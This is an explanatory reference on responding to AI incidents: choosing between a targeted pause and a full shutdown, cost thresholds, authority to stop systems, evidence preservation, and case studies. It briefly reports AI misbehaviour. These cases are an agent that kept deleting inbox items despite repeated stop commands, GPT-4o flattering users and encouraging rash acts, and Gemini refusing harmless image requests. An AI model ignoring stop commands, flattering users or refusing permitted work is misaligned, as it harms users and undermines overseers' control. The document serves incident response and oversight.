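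At Microsoft, 14.3% of the generative AI incidents that people reported moved to a different team after the first assignment, compared with about 9% of those that automatic monitors reported. Some moved because they needed several teams, so at most about one in seven went to the wrong team first. An incident lead should plan for such mistakes, but the figures don't show that early scoping is usually wrong. They are also only indirect evidence about scoping, because the right team can still misjudge how many jobs depend on its component. A retailer with fewer engineers and poorer logs than Microsoft may well do worse.

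*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) reports that about 96% of 156 severe incidents on Microsoft's model-serving platform affected a single endpoint, the address to which software sends its requests for a model. This favours a targeted pause if the retailer's four jobs use separate endpoints, but all four may call the same one. In about 69% of the incidents, the problem affected the whole model rather than only its text, image or speech functions, so pausing one job could leave others on the same endpoint exposed to the fault.

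Ranganathan and colleagues also take the 96% as a sign of effective containment on their platform, so a system without such barriers may do worse. About 74% of the incidents produced a general server error, which is easy to notice, unlike a polite wrong answer. These data are a reason to ask which jobs share an endpoint, but they don't give the retailer a usable probability.

### A simple rule for comparing the costs

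The lead can weigh the two risks with a short calculation. The rule below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from any standard or guide. It assumes the retailer has already paused refunds and covers only the other three jobs.

Let $p$ be the chance that the fault reaches the other use cases. Let $h$ be the hourly harm if it does, and $c$ the hourly cost of stopping them. If the jobs keep running, the expected harm is $p \times h$ an hour. If they stop, the cost is $c$ an hour whether or not the fault was there. The lead should therefore shut them down if

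$$p \times h > c, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{c}{h}.$$

Suppose the other three jobs handle 1,000 contacts an hour. If they share the fault, it costs 2% of those customers 60 euros each, so $h = 1{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 60 = 1{,}200$ euros an hour. A shutdown costs 0.30 euros a contact in delay and lost sales, so $c = 300$ euros an hour. The threshold is $300 / 1{,}200 = 0.25$, so the lead should stop everything if the chance of a shared fault is more than one in four.

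Suppose the change log shows only one recent change, Monday's edit to the refund instructions, which the other jobs never read. The lead might put $p$ at 0.05 rather than 0, because the edit could be a coincidence. The expected harm from leaving the other jobs on is 60 euros an hour, much less than the 300 that a shutdown would cost, so a targeted pause is better. If an engineer finds that the shared index is corrupted, $p$ might be 0.6. The expected harm is then 720 euros an hour, and a shutdown saves 420 euros an hour on average.

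The threshold does not depend on the number of contacts, which appears in both $h$ and $c$ and cancels out, leaving 0.30 euros divided by 1.20 euros of possible harm per contact. The retailer can therefore work out the threshold before any incident and use it in both quiet and busy periods, unless heavy traffic makes the fallback slower or more expensive.

The threshold depends heavily on the cost of the fallback. The figure of 0.30 euros is based on the assumption that most customers can use a tracking page or wait a few hours. If staff had to answer every contact at a cost of 3 euros, $c$ would be 3,000 euros and the threshold would be 2.5. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the rule would then never justify a shutdown, even if the lead were certain that the fault was shared. In that case the retailer should look for a cheaper fallback, such as fixed web pages, or a repair that leaves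 the jobs running.

The lead can also improve the estimate of $p$ by having staff read recent conversations from the other jobs. If the fault is present, each contact has a 98% chance of looking clean. Starting from $p = 0.6$, it takes 75 clean conversations in a row to bring the estimate below 0.25, by Bayes' rule:

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.98^{75}}{0.6 \times 0.98^{75} + 0.4} \approx 0.248.$$

At two minutes each, five people could read the 75 conversations in half an hour, working from the log while the assistant is off. Half an hour of shutdown costs 150 euros, compared with an expected 360 euros of harm from leaving the jobs running, so it makes sense to stop first and reopen if all 75 are clean. A single wrong answer of the same kind would be reason enough to keep the assistant off. The conversations must date from after the fault began, and the readers must know the right answers.

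### Where the rule breaks down

The rule needs a price for harm, but most people wouldn't accept any price for bodily or irreversible harm. If the assistant may be giving unsafe advice about gas heaters, the retailer should keep that use case paused until someone has good evidence that the fault doesn't affect it, instead of multiplying the value of a burnt house by a small probability. When stopping is also dangerous, as with the hospital's triage tool, the operator can compare the expected injuries from stopping and from continuing, and leave money out of the comparison.

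At 10:15 the lead may have no idea what $p$ is, but the rule only requires judging whether it is above or below the threshold. If colleagues' guesses run from 0.1 to 0.5, the lead can compare the two possible mistakes. Leaving the jobs on when the fault reaches them costs 900 euros an hour more than stopping them, while stopping them when they are healthy wastes 300. With these numbers, a short shutdown is the more cautious choice, as long as somebody uses the time to find out more. The lead should also consider who is guessing, since the engineer who maintains the index may be slow to suspect it.

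The harm and the cost often fall on different people. Customers bear most of the 1,200 euros in harm, while the retailer bears at least part of the 300 in lost sales. A lead whose bonus depends on sales will be tempted to count the 300 in full and discount the 1,200. A small group can also suffer a serious loss that doesn't show in the average. A cost of 0.30 euros a contact could mean that 990 customers lose nothing and ten lose 30 euros each, perhaps because they are deaf and the only other way to reach the company is by phone. The retailer could keep a staffed text chat open for those ten and then shut down the rest.

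The rule also treats $h$ as constant. If an agent writes wrong delivery dates into a database that other programs read, each hour of errors causes more errors elsewhere. Waiting then does more harm, so the lead should stop the agent at a lower probability.

### Who may order the pause

Many organisations haven't made clear who would answer for an AI failure. ISACA (2026), a professional association, asked more than 3,400 people in IT audit, security and related fields who would ultimately be responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. The board or executives were named by 28%, the head of technology by 18% and the head of information security by 13%, while 20% didn't know. Staff who don't know who is responsible for the harm may well not know who has the authority to stop it, which is a separate question.

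Saul wants companies to base approval levels on business impact as well as technical severity, and to decide in advance who can accept the cost of each containment option. The person on call could lead the incident until someone more senior takes over, with a limit on how much interruptions may cost the company. With a limit of 1,000 euros, the on-call lead at the retailer could stop the three healthy jobs for just over three hours without asking anyone. This gives the company time to reach an executive without having to explain retrieval-augmented generation to them while customers are losing money.

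The authority also has to cover the systems involved. *AI IR Checklist Preparation* (2020), also by bnh.ai, tells organisations to confirm before an incident that responders are authorised across all IT systems. The retailer's lead may control the assistant but have no authority over the payment service or the nightly refund job.

People also have to feel able to use their authority. Microsoft lists "psychologically safe escalation", where staff can raise an alarm without fear of blame, among the fundamentals of incident response. Under the retailer's numbers, a shutdown is the right decision at $p = 0.3$, but seven times out of ten it will turn out to have stopped healthy jobs unnecessarily. If a manager criticises the lead each time that happens, the lead will learn to wait.

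### Plans written before launch

Brennen recommends a short-term containment plan that sets out what to do with the system while staff look for the cause. It belongs with a wider policy covering nine topics, including who makes decisions during an incident, how to sort incidents by urgency, and how to reproduce and verify a failure.

The policy also has to specify when staff should watch a failing system and when they should stop it. The bnh.ai preparation checklist calls these approaches "Watch and Learn" and "Disrupt and Disconnect", and tells organisations to agree on a procedure for departing from their default. For malfunctions, the default should nearly always be to disconnect.

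A useful plan can be short. Saul suggests a decision tree for each component that lists the component's purpose, the ways to contain it, the business cost of each option and who can approve that cost. Engineers, incident responders and business staff should check it together, because an engineer may not know that the repairs team has only two people answering phones. A copy of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework Playbook on myctrl.tools also recommends setting thresholds for deactivation and working out what else bypassing or switching off a component will affect.

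The retailer could fit the essentials of its plan into one table.

| Job | Shared parts it uses | Fallback | Stop at once if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Model, index, filters | Staff with a checked copy of the policy | Staff confirm two wrong refusals in an hour |
| Order tracking | Model, filters | Tracking page on the website | One customer sees another's order |
| Product questions | Model, index, filters | Printed manuals and product pages | The assistant gives any unsafe advice |
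| Repairs | Model, index, filters | Phone line | Staff find two false bookings in an hour |

With this table, the support desk could have paused refunds without a meeting once it had confirmed two wrong refusals, probably some minutes before 10:15. The limits are guesses, and the retailer should adjust them once it sees how many false alarms they cause. It also has to keep the second column up to date. If an engineer connects order tracking to the index in March and nobody updates the table, the lead will leave a faulty job running in April.

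### How fast organisations think they could stop

Deciding to stop an AI system does little good if nobody can do it quickly. In the same poll, ISACA asked respondents how quickly their organisations could halt an AI system because of a security incident. It found that 56% didn't know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% said it would take longer. Among respondents in Europe, ISACA (2026) found that 59% didn't know and 21% thought they could do it within half an hour.

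Many of the quick estimates are probably optimistic. According to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*, only 12% of respondents said that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. Since 32% expected to finish within an hour, at least 20% expected to do so without a regularly tested process. In ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39% didn't know whether their organisation had such a process at all.

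Many respondents work in audit, governance or privacy and would never stop an AI system themselves, so the 56% doesn't show that more than half of organisations are unable to do it. Somebody in engineering may know exactly how long it takes. The question also concerned security incidents, and a wrong refusal may never reach the security team. Still, an auditor or privacy officer may be the first to notice an AI failure, and needs at least to know whom to call.

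Organisations should measure separately how long a targeted pause and a full shutdown take. A company that can cancel its model key in two minutes but needs four hours to separate refunds from the other jobs can't, in practice, make a targeted pause in the first hours. At the retailer's rates, and with $p = 0.05$, closing everything for those four hours would cost 1,200 euros, whereas leaving the other jobs on would have caused an expected 240 euros of harm. The difference of 960 euros is a rough guide to what a working refund switch is worth in a single incident.

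### Widening and lifting the pause

The first decision will often need correcting, so the lead should write down what would make the pause wider and what would end it when ordering it. Microsoft recommends that each stage of the response have entry and exit criteria and triggers for escalation. It leaves the numbers to each organisation. For a pause of refunds at 10:15, the retailer could use these triggers:

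- If staff confirm one wrong answer of the same kind in product questions or repairs, stop every job that uses the index.
- If engineers find that the provider changed the model overnight, recalculate $p$ for all four jobs and compare it with the threshold.
- If nobody has positive evidence by 11:15 that the fault is confined to refunds, stop the other jobs that share a part with it until somebody does.

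The deadline matters because the team won't get evidence about the jobs that look healthy unless someone looks for it. Without a deadline, a targeted pause tends to continue by default while everyone works on the refund problem. The lead should assign at least one person to check the other jobs and do nothing else.

The NIST playbook also recommends setting criteria for putting repaired components back into service. A practical condition is that engineers have changed something that could plausibly have caused the wrong refusals, and that the assistant now correctly handles the requests it is known to have mishandled in repeated tests. A drop in complaints isn't enough, since complaints about refunds will fall anyway once staff take over the decisions. Requiring a proven cause could keep the assistant off for good, because an investigation may never find one.

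The retailer can then reopen refunds with staff approving every refusal. An error in this period takes staff a few minutes to correct, and the customer still gets the money. The 59 clean results mentioned earlier are enough to rule out an error rate of one in twenty with 95% confidence, but the retailer will probably want a stricter standard before it removes the human check. Ruling out one in 200 takes 598 correct decisions in a row on valid requests, or about three hours at 200 such requests an hour. If a wrong refusal is confirmed during that time, staff should take over refunds again immediately.

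After a full shutdown, the jobs can come back at different times. Order tracking can come back first, because it doesn't use the index and a wrong delivery date does little harm. Advice about gas heaters should come back last, after somebody who knows the products has checked the answers.

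## What companies stopped in past incidents, and what followed

Public databases list thousands of AI incidents, but few entries record which part of a system the company stopped, how quickly it acted, or what it left running.

### How often the news reports a restriction

*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest count of responses to AI incidents. It covers 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article for each entry. A language model, GPT-5-mini, extracted every response mentioned in each article, whether by the company or anyone else, and found at least one in 6,902 articles. It then gave each article's list of responses up to five of 32 labels, such as "Incident Investigation" or "System & Feature Restrictions". A formatting problem removed nine entries, leaving 6,893.

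Depending on the database, 19.5% to 25.2% of the classified entries reported that somebody had restricted or withdrawn an AI system. These shares exclude articles in which the model found no response, and including them lowers the range to between 14% and 18%. Investigations (30.1% to 42.8% of classified entries) and lawsuits or action by the authorities (33.5% to 44.6%) were more common.

Journalists hear about lawsuits, but a company that turns off a feature for an afternoon has little reason to tell them. News reports therefore don't show that four companies in five leave a failing system on. They can also overcount restrictions, because an article may report one that a company announced but never carried out.

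The labels used by Popchanovska and colleagues do not separate a targeted pause from a full shutdown, which limits their use in choosing between the two. "System & Feature Restrictions" covers both disabling one feature of a chatbot and taking a whole service offline. A second label covers limits on where or how people use a system, such as withdrawal from one country, and the published shares combine both labels. The labels do not include times, and the study did not examine whether any response reduced harm.

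The labelling is also rough. Two people independently labelled a sample of 300 entries. One applied "System & Feature Restrictions" 39 times and the other 56 times, while the model applied it 50 times. The worked examples include both a missed restriction and a wrongly applied label. The publisher CNET paused its AI-written articles after errors were found in them, but neither CNET entry received a restriction label. An entry about ChatGPT falsely calling a Norwegian man a murderer did receive one, although the only restriction in the article was Apple's suspension of an unrelated news feature.

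One of Popchanovska and colleagues' worked examples resembles the kettle case. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The airline noted the error so it could update the chatbot, but refused the refund, and a tribunal later ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. The example lists no pause among the reported responses. Anyone who asked the same question before the update could have received the same wrong answer.

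The count shows little more than that restrictions are a common response. Seeing how companies set the limits of a pause requires looking at individual cases.

### Pausing one feature

In early February 2024, Google added an image generator to its Gemini chatbot. Users soon found that it misrepresented the race of historical figures. Google had paused the feature by 22 February, according to *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024). In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), Google senior vice president Raghavan described a narrower pause, in which the company turned off only images of people. The rest of the chatbot stayed on, and Raghavan stressed that Gemini was separate from Google Search.

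Raghavan gave two causes. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people when somebody asked for, say, a football player, but had made no exception for requests where showing a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

The pause covered more than the fault, since many pictures of people were fine, but it was probably still a sensible choice. Software can recognise a request for a person fairly easily. Requests for people from a particular historical setting are harder to spot, because users who want a medieval king don't write "historical" in the prompt. During the pause, nobody could get even an ordinary picture of someone walking a dog. The pause also couldn't help with the second fault, because the system now refused every picture of a person.

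Apple paused its feature more slowly. Some iPhones used a language model to condense several notifications into one. In December 2024, some BBC readers received a summary with the false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the head of a health insurer, had shot himself. The BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports that the broadcaster complained that month and that Apple replied in January, promising an update to make clearer when AI had written a summary. After more criticism and another error, this time in a summary of Washington Post stories, Apple disabled summaries for all news and entertainment apps.

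Apple's first remedy was a label telling readers to be careful, which did not contain the problem because a false headline would still appear beside the BBC's logo. The pause also took time to reach people, because Apple delivered it in a software update. It came first to test versions of the iPhone software, and MacRumors (2025) listed it in the notes for the public release on 27 January. Phones without the update presumably kept summarising the news.

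Apple apparently turned off summaries by app category, which was too broad. A writer at 9to5Mac found that Disney+, YouTube and the music-recognition app Shazam had also lost their summaries, and could see no reason for this. The pause also did not cover every app the fault could affect. Summaries continued for other kinds of apps, now in italics, and a model that garbles headlines can also garble a message from a friend. Apple seems to have drawn the line by how much harm an error could do, which is defensible because a garbled message misleads one person, who can open the original.

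The campaign group Reporters Without Borders wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines. No language model could meet that condition, and Apple restored news summaries without meeting it in July 2025, in a test version of the next iPhone software, AppleInsider reported. Users now had to opt in, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*, and saw a red warning that a summary might change a headline's meaning. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* soon reported strange news summaries again. These came from test software, so they are weak evidence about the finished product, but they suggest that Apple had improved the warnings and left the fault largely unfixed.

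### Pausing for one person

The narrowest pause in this group covered only videos of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr. OpenAI's Sora app turns written requests into realistic videos. Within three weeks of its launch in 2025, users had made and spread videos of King making racist remarks and stealing from a grocery store, according to Michigan Public (2025). OpenAI announced late on 16 October that it had blocked new videos of him. It acted only after King's estate asked it to, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Pauses Sora 2 Depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

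The refund assistant had malfunctioned, but Sora made what users asked for, and OpenAI had no restriction in place to prevent it. The lack of a restriction affected other people too, and the families of several other dead celebrities had already objected to videos of their relatives. OpenAI said other estates could also ask it to exclude a likeness, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr*.

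OpenAI therefore acted only after a family had discovered the harm and objected, so the pause didn't protect people who had nobody to speak for them. OpenAI didn't block all historical figures because it saw strong free speech interests in depicting them. It could have blocked them all for a few days while it worked out a rule, though this would also have blocked some harmless history videos.

A block on new videos leaves the old ones in circulation. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Halts Depictions of MLK After ‘Disrespectful’ Videos* (2025) describes a fake video, posted directly beneath OpenAI's announcement, in which King swears. The video may well predate the block, in which case the block was working. But the harm continued because OpenAI could control its own app but not the copies on other sites.

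### Waymo's widening pauses

In May 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, paused freeway rides after its cars had driven into freeway construction zones. It kept its cars running on city streets, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reports that a recall followed in June, after 13 incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. The recall covered 3,871 driving systems, according to the report filed with NHTSA, the US road safety agency. These were the systems able to drive on freeways without a human driver, and they were to stay off freeways until they had new software.

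Waymo later returned to the freeways, and its cars entered work zones again. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles changed the company's permit, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Potter also mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass police who were holding back traffic. The department's spokesperson said the order covered both operating and testing driverless cars on every freeway in the state (Inquisitr, *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets*, 2026).

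The department has no authority outside California, so its order covered only part of Waymo's freeway service. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had been offering freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, two in California and the others in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Waymo stopped freeway rides in those three cities as well, but only days after the California order. Unless the cars there ran different software, the same fault could have appeared on an Arizona freeway in the meantime. The wider pause more closely matched where the fault was likely to occur.

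City service continued through both pauses. Waymo says its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, so a fault in handling them might also matter on city streets. An error could be more serious on a freeway because cars travel faster there, and the car may be more easily confused when a crew closes a lane with little more than a line of cones. These are reasons to treat freeways differently, but they don't show that the fault is absent in the city.

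The failure's return is more informative about reopening than about the choice of scope. Waymo chose a plausible boundary for the pause in May and kept to it. Its software changes either did not fix the problem or fixed one version of it before the cars encountered another. Waymo's tests before reopening evidently did not reveal this.

### Taking ChatGPT offline in March 2023

OpenAI stopped all of ChatGPT on 20 March 2023, after users began to see the titles of other people's conversations. The problem came from a cache of user data. ChatGPT's servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, and each connection returned replies in the order it received requests. If a server cancelled a request after sending it, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next request could receive it. This usually produced an error message, but sometimes the leftover data was of the expected type, and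 the server showed one customer's data to another.

The times below come from OpenAI's later technical account and its status log, *ChatGPT Web Interface Incident* (2023). The log gives no time zone, but its times fit Coordinated Universal Time, so the list shows them converted to Pacific time.

- **1:00 a.m.** A change to a server causes many more cancelled requests, and the leak begins.
- **9:41 a.m.** OpenAI posts that it is investigating a problem with the ChatGPT website.
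- **About 10:00 a.m.** The period of exposure ends, presumably because OpenAI takes ChatGPT offline.
- **11:58 a.m.** OpenAI announces that it has found the root cause.
- **1:12 p.m.** It begins to release a fix gradually.
- **2:14 p.m.** ChatGPT is back, without users' past conversations.
- **7:54 p.m.** Everyone has access again, and OpenAI is still restoring past conversations.

If ChatGPT went offline at about ten, OpenAI stopped the harm roughly two hours before it announced the cause. It kept the service offline for about four hours in all.

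The obvious targeted pause was to switch off the list of past conversations, where the symptom was visible, but that would probably not have stopped two other leaks. OpenAI discovered only later that the same bug had reached its payment pages. During the nine hours, a subscriber who opened the account page might have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and the last four digits and expiry date of a credit card. The bug had also sent some subscription emails to the wrong people.

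OpenAI calculated that the bug might have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active in those nine hours. A shutdown could not recall emails already sent, but OpenAI believed that the number of subscribers whose details someone else actually received was extremely low.

Another OpenAI status entry (OpenAI, 2023) records an outage earlier that night, which began at about 2:18 a.m. Pacific time and which staff marked as resolved at 3:17. OpenAI has not linked the outage to the bug, but a link is possible because the bug mostly produced errors and had started about an hour before the outage. If the two were linked, staff fixed the symptom they could see on a graph and declared the incident over while the leak continued for almost seven more hours.

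ChatGPT's return without past conversations may have been unplanned, though it looks like a careful reopening in stages. The status log describes a "loss of conversation history" whose cause engineers had to find separately, and a few hours of history never came back. Anyone planning a full shutdown should expect the restart to cause its own problems.

After the shutdown, Italy's data protection authority cited the leak when it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. According to Popchanovska and colleagues, OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy, had 20 days to report what it had done, and reopened there in the spring after correcting several of the violations.

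### Rolling back GPT-4o in April 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter people. OpenAI had no single feature to pause, because the fault was in the model and could show up in any conversation. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, called the new version "overly flattering or agreeable". *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its fuller account, says the model also fed users' anger, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts, which could endanger somebody in a mental health crisis.

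The update began to reach users on Thursday 24 April and had reached all of them by Friday. OpenAI watched early use for two days and decided on Sunday that the behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the model's written instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old model back first, and paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder (2025).

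The order of these steps makes sense because new instructions were quick to release and, in OpenAI's judgement, removed much of the harm while the slower rollback went ahead. OpenAI kept ChatGPT running throughout. It published no measurements, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the new instructions achieved.

OpenAI's two days of watching are harder to defend. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because its other tests looked good. It therefore had some evidence of a fault by Friday. It also had an unusually easy fallback, because the previous version had been serving everyone a few days earlier. When stopping is that easy, the decision rule for weighing the two options favours acting on a fairly small probability of harm. However, OpenAI had not yet seen the new model in general use,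 and a company would release very little if it rolled back after every uneasy comment.

OpenAI describes the change it made on Sunday night as "immediate action". That is fair if the delay is measured from when the company reached its conclusion, but the change came more than two days late for anyone whose delusions the model had encouraged on Friday.

### The cases compared

| Case | What went wrong | What the company stopped | How soon | What stayed on | How the boundary worked out |
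|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Users saw other people's data | All of ChatGPT | About nine hours after the faulty change | Nothing | It covered leaks that staff found only later |
| Gemini, February 2024 | Pictures misrepresented historical figures | Pictures of people | Within three weeks of launch | The rest of the chatbot | It covered the bad pictures and many harmless ones |
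| Apple, January 2025 | Summaries invented news | Summaries for news and entertainment apps | The month after the BBC complained | Summaries for other apps | It included apps with no known problem; odd summaries appeared after the return |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | The model flattered users and encouraged rash acts | The new version | New instructions on the fourth day, most of the rollback by the sixth | ChatGPT, on the old version | It reached every conversation |
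| Sora, October 2025 | Users made degrading videos of King | New videos of King | About three weeks after launch | Videos of other dead public figures | Other families had to make their own requests |
| Waymo, 2026 | Cars entered freeway construction zones | Freeway rides | In May, weeks after the first incidents; again in November | Rides on city streets | The failure returned after the first pause; the second began in one state and spread to all markets |

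Only the ChatGPT shutdown resembles the first hours as the retailer's lead would experience them. The other companies took days or weeks, and in the Apple and Sora cases they acted after an outside organisation had complained. The ChatGPT shutdown may have been faster because personal data had leaked. Everybody at a technology company recognises a leak as an emergency, and the law treats it as one, but they can argue for weeks about whether a bad summary is serious. This is only a guess, since the table has just one such case.

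The narrow pauses followed existing boundaries. Apple's covered a category of apps, California's applied within the state, and OpenAI's covered one named person, whose estate had complained. None of these boundaries matched the limits of a technical fault. That is probably unavoidable in a hurry, because staff can only use the switches they have, but the parts left running then need a separate check. Raghavan promised extensive testing before Google turned pictures of people back on, but described no check of the features that had stayed on.

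### How far the cases can guide a decision

Four of these six responses were targeted pauses. That proportion doesn't show how often a targeted pause is the right choice, because this section covers only well-known incidents. A company that pauses one feature within ten minutes of noticing a fault and apologises to twelve customers won't make international news. The sample therefore leaves out many of the fastest responses and probably makes companies look slower than they are. It also leaves out failures that nobody outside the company noticed, which may have lasted much longer.

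Three of the six cases come from OpenAI, and all six involve large technology companies with their own engineers. A retailer that rents its model can shut off fewer parts of the system and has less information. Most of the details come from the companies themselves, which choose what to publish and have an incentive to present their response as prompt.

Nobody observed what would have happened if these companies had chosen differently. Google might have fixed its pictures just as quickly with the feature on, and Apple might have avoided a month of criticism by pausing in December. Only OpenAI, in the ChatGPT case, published enough about the mechanism for an outsider to work out what a narrower pause would have missed. That conclusion still relies on facts OpenAI did not have at ten in the morning. If the bug had affected only conversation titles, the same shutdown would have looked excessive.

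The ChatGPT case still shows that a fault in a shared component can affect much more than the first symptom suggests, but the retailer's lead can't tell from it how likely that is.

To get better evidence, Popchanovska and colleagues want to link the responses in their data to later outcomes, such as whether the failure recurred and how long the harm lasted. A company can collect more useful data for itself by recording, after each pause, whether any part it left on turned out to be faulty and whether any part it stopped was healthy. After a dozen incidents, the retailer would have a rough estimate of how often a fault in one job affects the others.

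## Stopping the system without destroying the evidence

Staff can lose evidence while carrying out whichever pause the retailer's lead chooses. Restarting a server can wipe its temporary memory, and correcting the refund instructions by typing over them deletes the text the assistant was following at 9:40.

The risk of losing evidence is greatest with an agent. A language model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's program holds a running text of the task, called the context, and sends it to the model each time. The context contains every instruction, reply and tool result. If the program stops before saving it, nobody can read what the model was working from when it failed. Many programs also replace the older parts of a long context with a summary, which is called compaction.

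*First Hours* (AI Investigations, 2026), a playbook for incidents involving agents, describes an agent that kept deleting items from an inbox despite repeated stop commands, until its operator killed the process at the machine. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model act on a user's accounts. The central question afterwards was what compaction had removed from the agent's context, and the accepted explanation is the operator's own reconstruction.

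### Whether to copy or contain first

Microsoft recommends containment before investigation. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends "forensic copies before containment", meaning copies good enough to serve as evidence later. *Building an AI Incident Response Runbook* (Harkusha, 2026) sets aside the first hour for saving evidence and the next three for containment. On that timetable, the retailer's assistant would wrongly refuse ten more customers before containment began, and as many as forty before it finished.

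Harkusha has good reason to worry about evidence. In a hypothetical case, a financial assistant tells users how to dodge transaction fees, and engineers quickly correct its instructions and wipe the logs of the affected conversations. When a regulator asks what the assistant told people, the company can't show it, and the well-meant clean-up looks like deliberate destruction of evidence.

The coalition's own containment list could also lead responders to destroy evidence. For an assistant with memory, the list includes resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, which would erase the records an investigator most needs unless staff have copied them first. The same table includes the advice to copy first, but a responder who goes straight to the containment steps under pressure could easily miss it.

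Much of the disagreement comes from treating copying as part of investigating. Microsoft's rule is about investigation, but saving a copy may take only a minute and doesn't require knowing why the system failed. Microsoft's examples of containment, such as disabling a feature or throttling access, also don't change the logs or the index. The retailer can therefore switch off refunds at 10:15, start copying at 10:20 and lose almost no evidence.

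The quickest way to stop the harm can also destroy evidence. If harm is continuing, staff should choose the control that stops it while disturbing the least evidence. Switching off a use case or cancelling an agent's credentials disturbs little, while killing the agent's process erases whatever it hasn't saved. Suspending the process is less destructive because it freezes the program with its memory intact, so an engineer can copy the memory later. If killing the process is the only option, somebody should photograph the screen first if there is time, and write down when the process was killed and who made the decision.

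AI Investigations says that cancelling credentials leaves an agent's memory fully preserved. However, the agent keeps running without access and may soon alter that memory by filling its context with error messages, triggering a compaction or changing its own files. Staff should therefore suspend it soon after cancelling the credentials.

If the harm is over for now, as with last night's 5,000 wrong letters, staff can copy the evidence before stopping the system, provided they finish before the program runs again. If anybody could be injured, they should stop the system in the fastest safe way, even if evidence is lost.

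The playbook also suggests watching a harmful agent for 60 seconds before stopping it, where that is safe, because its actions are evidence. For the retailer, the wait would add a sixth of a wrongful refusal on average. For an agent sending 50 wrong emails a second, it would let another 3,000 go out, so the advice is only good when the harm is slow.

Most destructive steps have an alternative that keeps the evidence. An engineer can connect an assistant to a new, empty memory and keep the old one instead of resetting it, or move a suspect policy somewhere the search doesn't reach instead of deleting it from the index. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, advises that containment should be reversible. This also helps preserve evidence, since staff can only undo a change if they have kept what was there before.

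### What to copy, most perishable first

The table follows the order in AI Investigations' playbook, with the live session and the program's memory combined.

| Evidence | What to copy | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Live session and working memory | The conversation on screen, the full scroll of commands and results, an export of the session, and the program's memory if somebody knows how | The program stops, restarts or compacts its context |
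| Local files | The program's whole folder, including session logs, stored memory, instructions, settings and the document index | Somebody tidies up, or a scheduled job overwrites them |
| Supplier logs | Requests and replies for the account, and the record of who used it | The supplier deletes them, possibly within 30 days |
| Logs of the tools used | Payment records, deleted email, database histories and records of access | Each service has its own limit; email trash often empties after about 30 days |
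| Public outputs | Posts, sent messages and published code, with the address, a screenshot and the time | The author or the website takes them down |
| Witnesses' accounts | What each person saw and did, written separately | Memories fade within days, and people absorb each other's version |

The playbook is an early version based on published incidents and describes itself as "not yet battle-tested". Its order is a sensible default for one person working alone. A team can work on several rows at once, and should start with whatever will disappear first in its own system. At the retailer, the customers' conversations are probably safe in a log. If the document index rebuilds every night, it may be more urgent, because any old policy in it could be gone by morning.

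Copying a program's memory takes some skill. AI Investigations advises responders who don't have it to move on rather than spend the hour learning.

The retailer can't copy the supplier's logs, so on the first day it should ask the supplier in a request naming the account and the period to keep the records for longer. The supplier may have nothing to keep if the retailer's contract prohibits it from storing conversations.

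Taking down a harmful post or other public output also removes evidence, so it creates the same conflict as stopping the system. In an incident involving an OpenClaw agent and the Matplotlib software project, the published post is the main evidence. Staff should save a copy with its address and time before they remove anything.

Witness accounts come last in the table, but writing one takes ten minutes and doesn't delay anybody else. The person who took the kettle complaint at 9:40 should write down what the customer said before hearing a colleague's theory about an old policy. Otherwise, the account may mention a 10-day limit that the customer never brought up.

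### The settings to record

A saved conversation shows what the assistant told the customer. To find out why, an investigator also needs to know how the system was set up at that moment.

| Setting | What to save | What it could settle about the kettle |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and the address that answered the request | Whether the supplier changed the model overnight |
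| Instructions | The full text for each job, with its history of edits | Whether Monday's edit altered the return period |
| Sampling settings | Temperature and similar values | Whether somebody had made the assistant's answers more variable |
| Retrieved documents | The text, version and source of every passage sent to the model | Whether the model received a 10-day policy |
| Tool calls | The tool, the inputs, the result and any human approval | Whether the order system returned the right purchase date |
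| Filter versions | The rules in force, and anything they blocked or changed | Whether a filter cut something out of the request or the reply |

Sampling settings control how randomly the system picks each word. Harkusha recommends saving top-k as well as temperature. Top-k limits the choice to the *k* most likely words.

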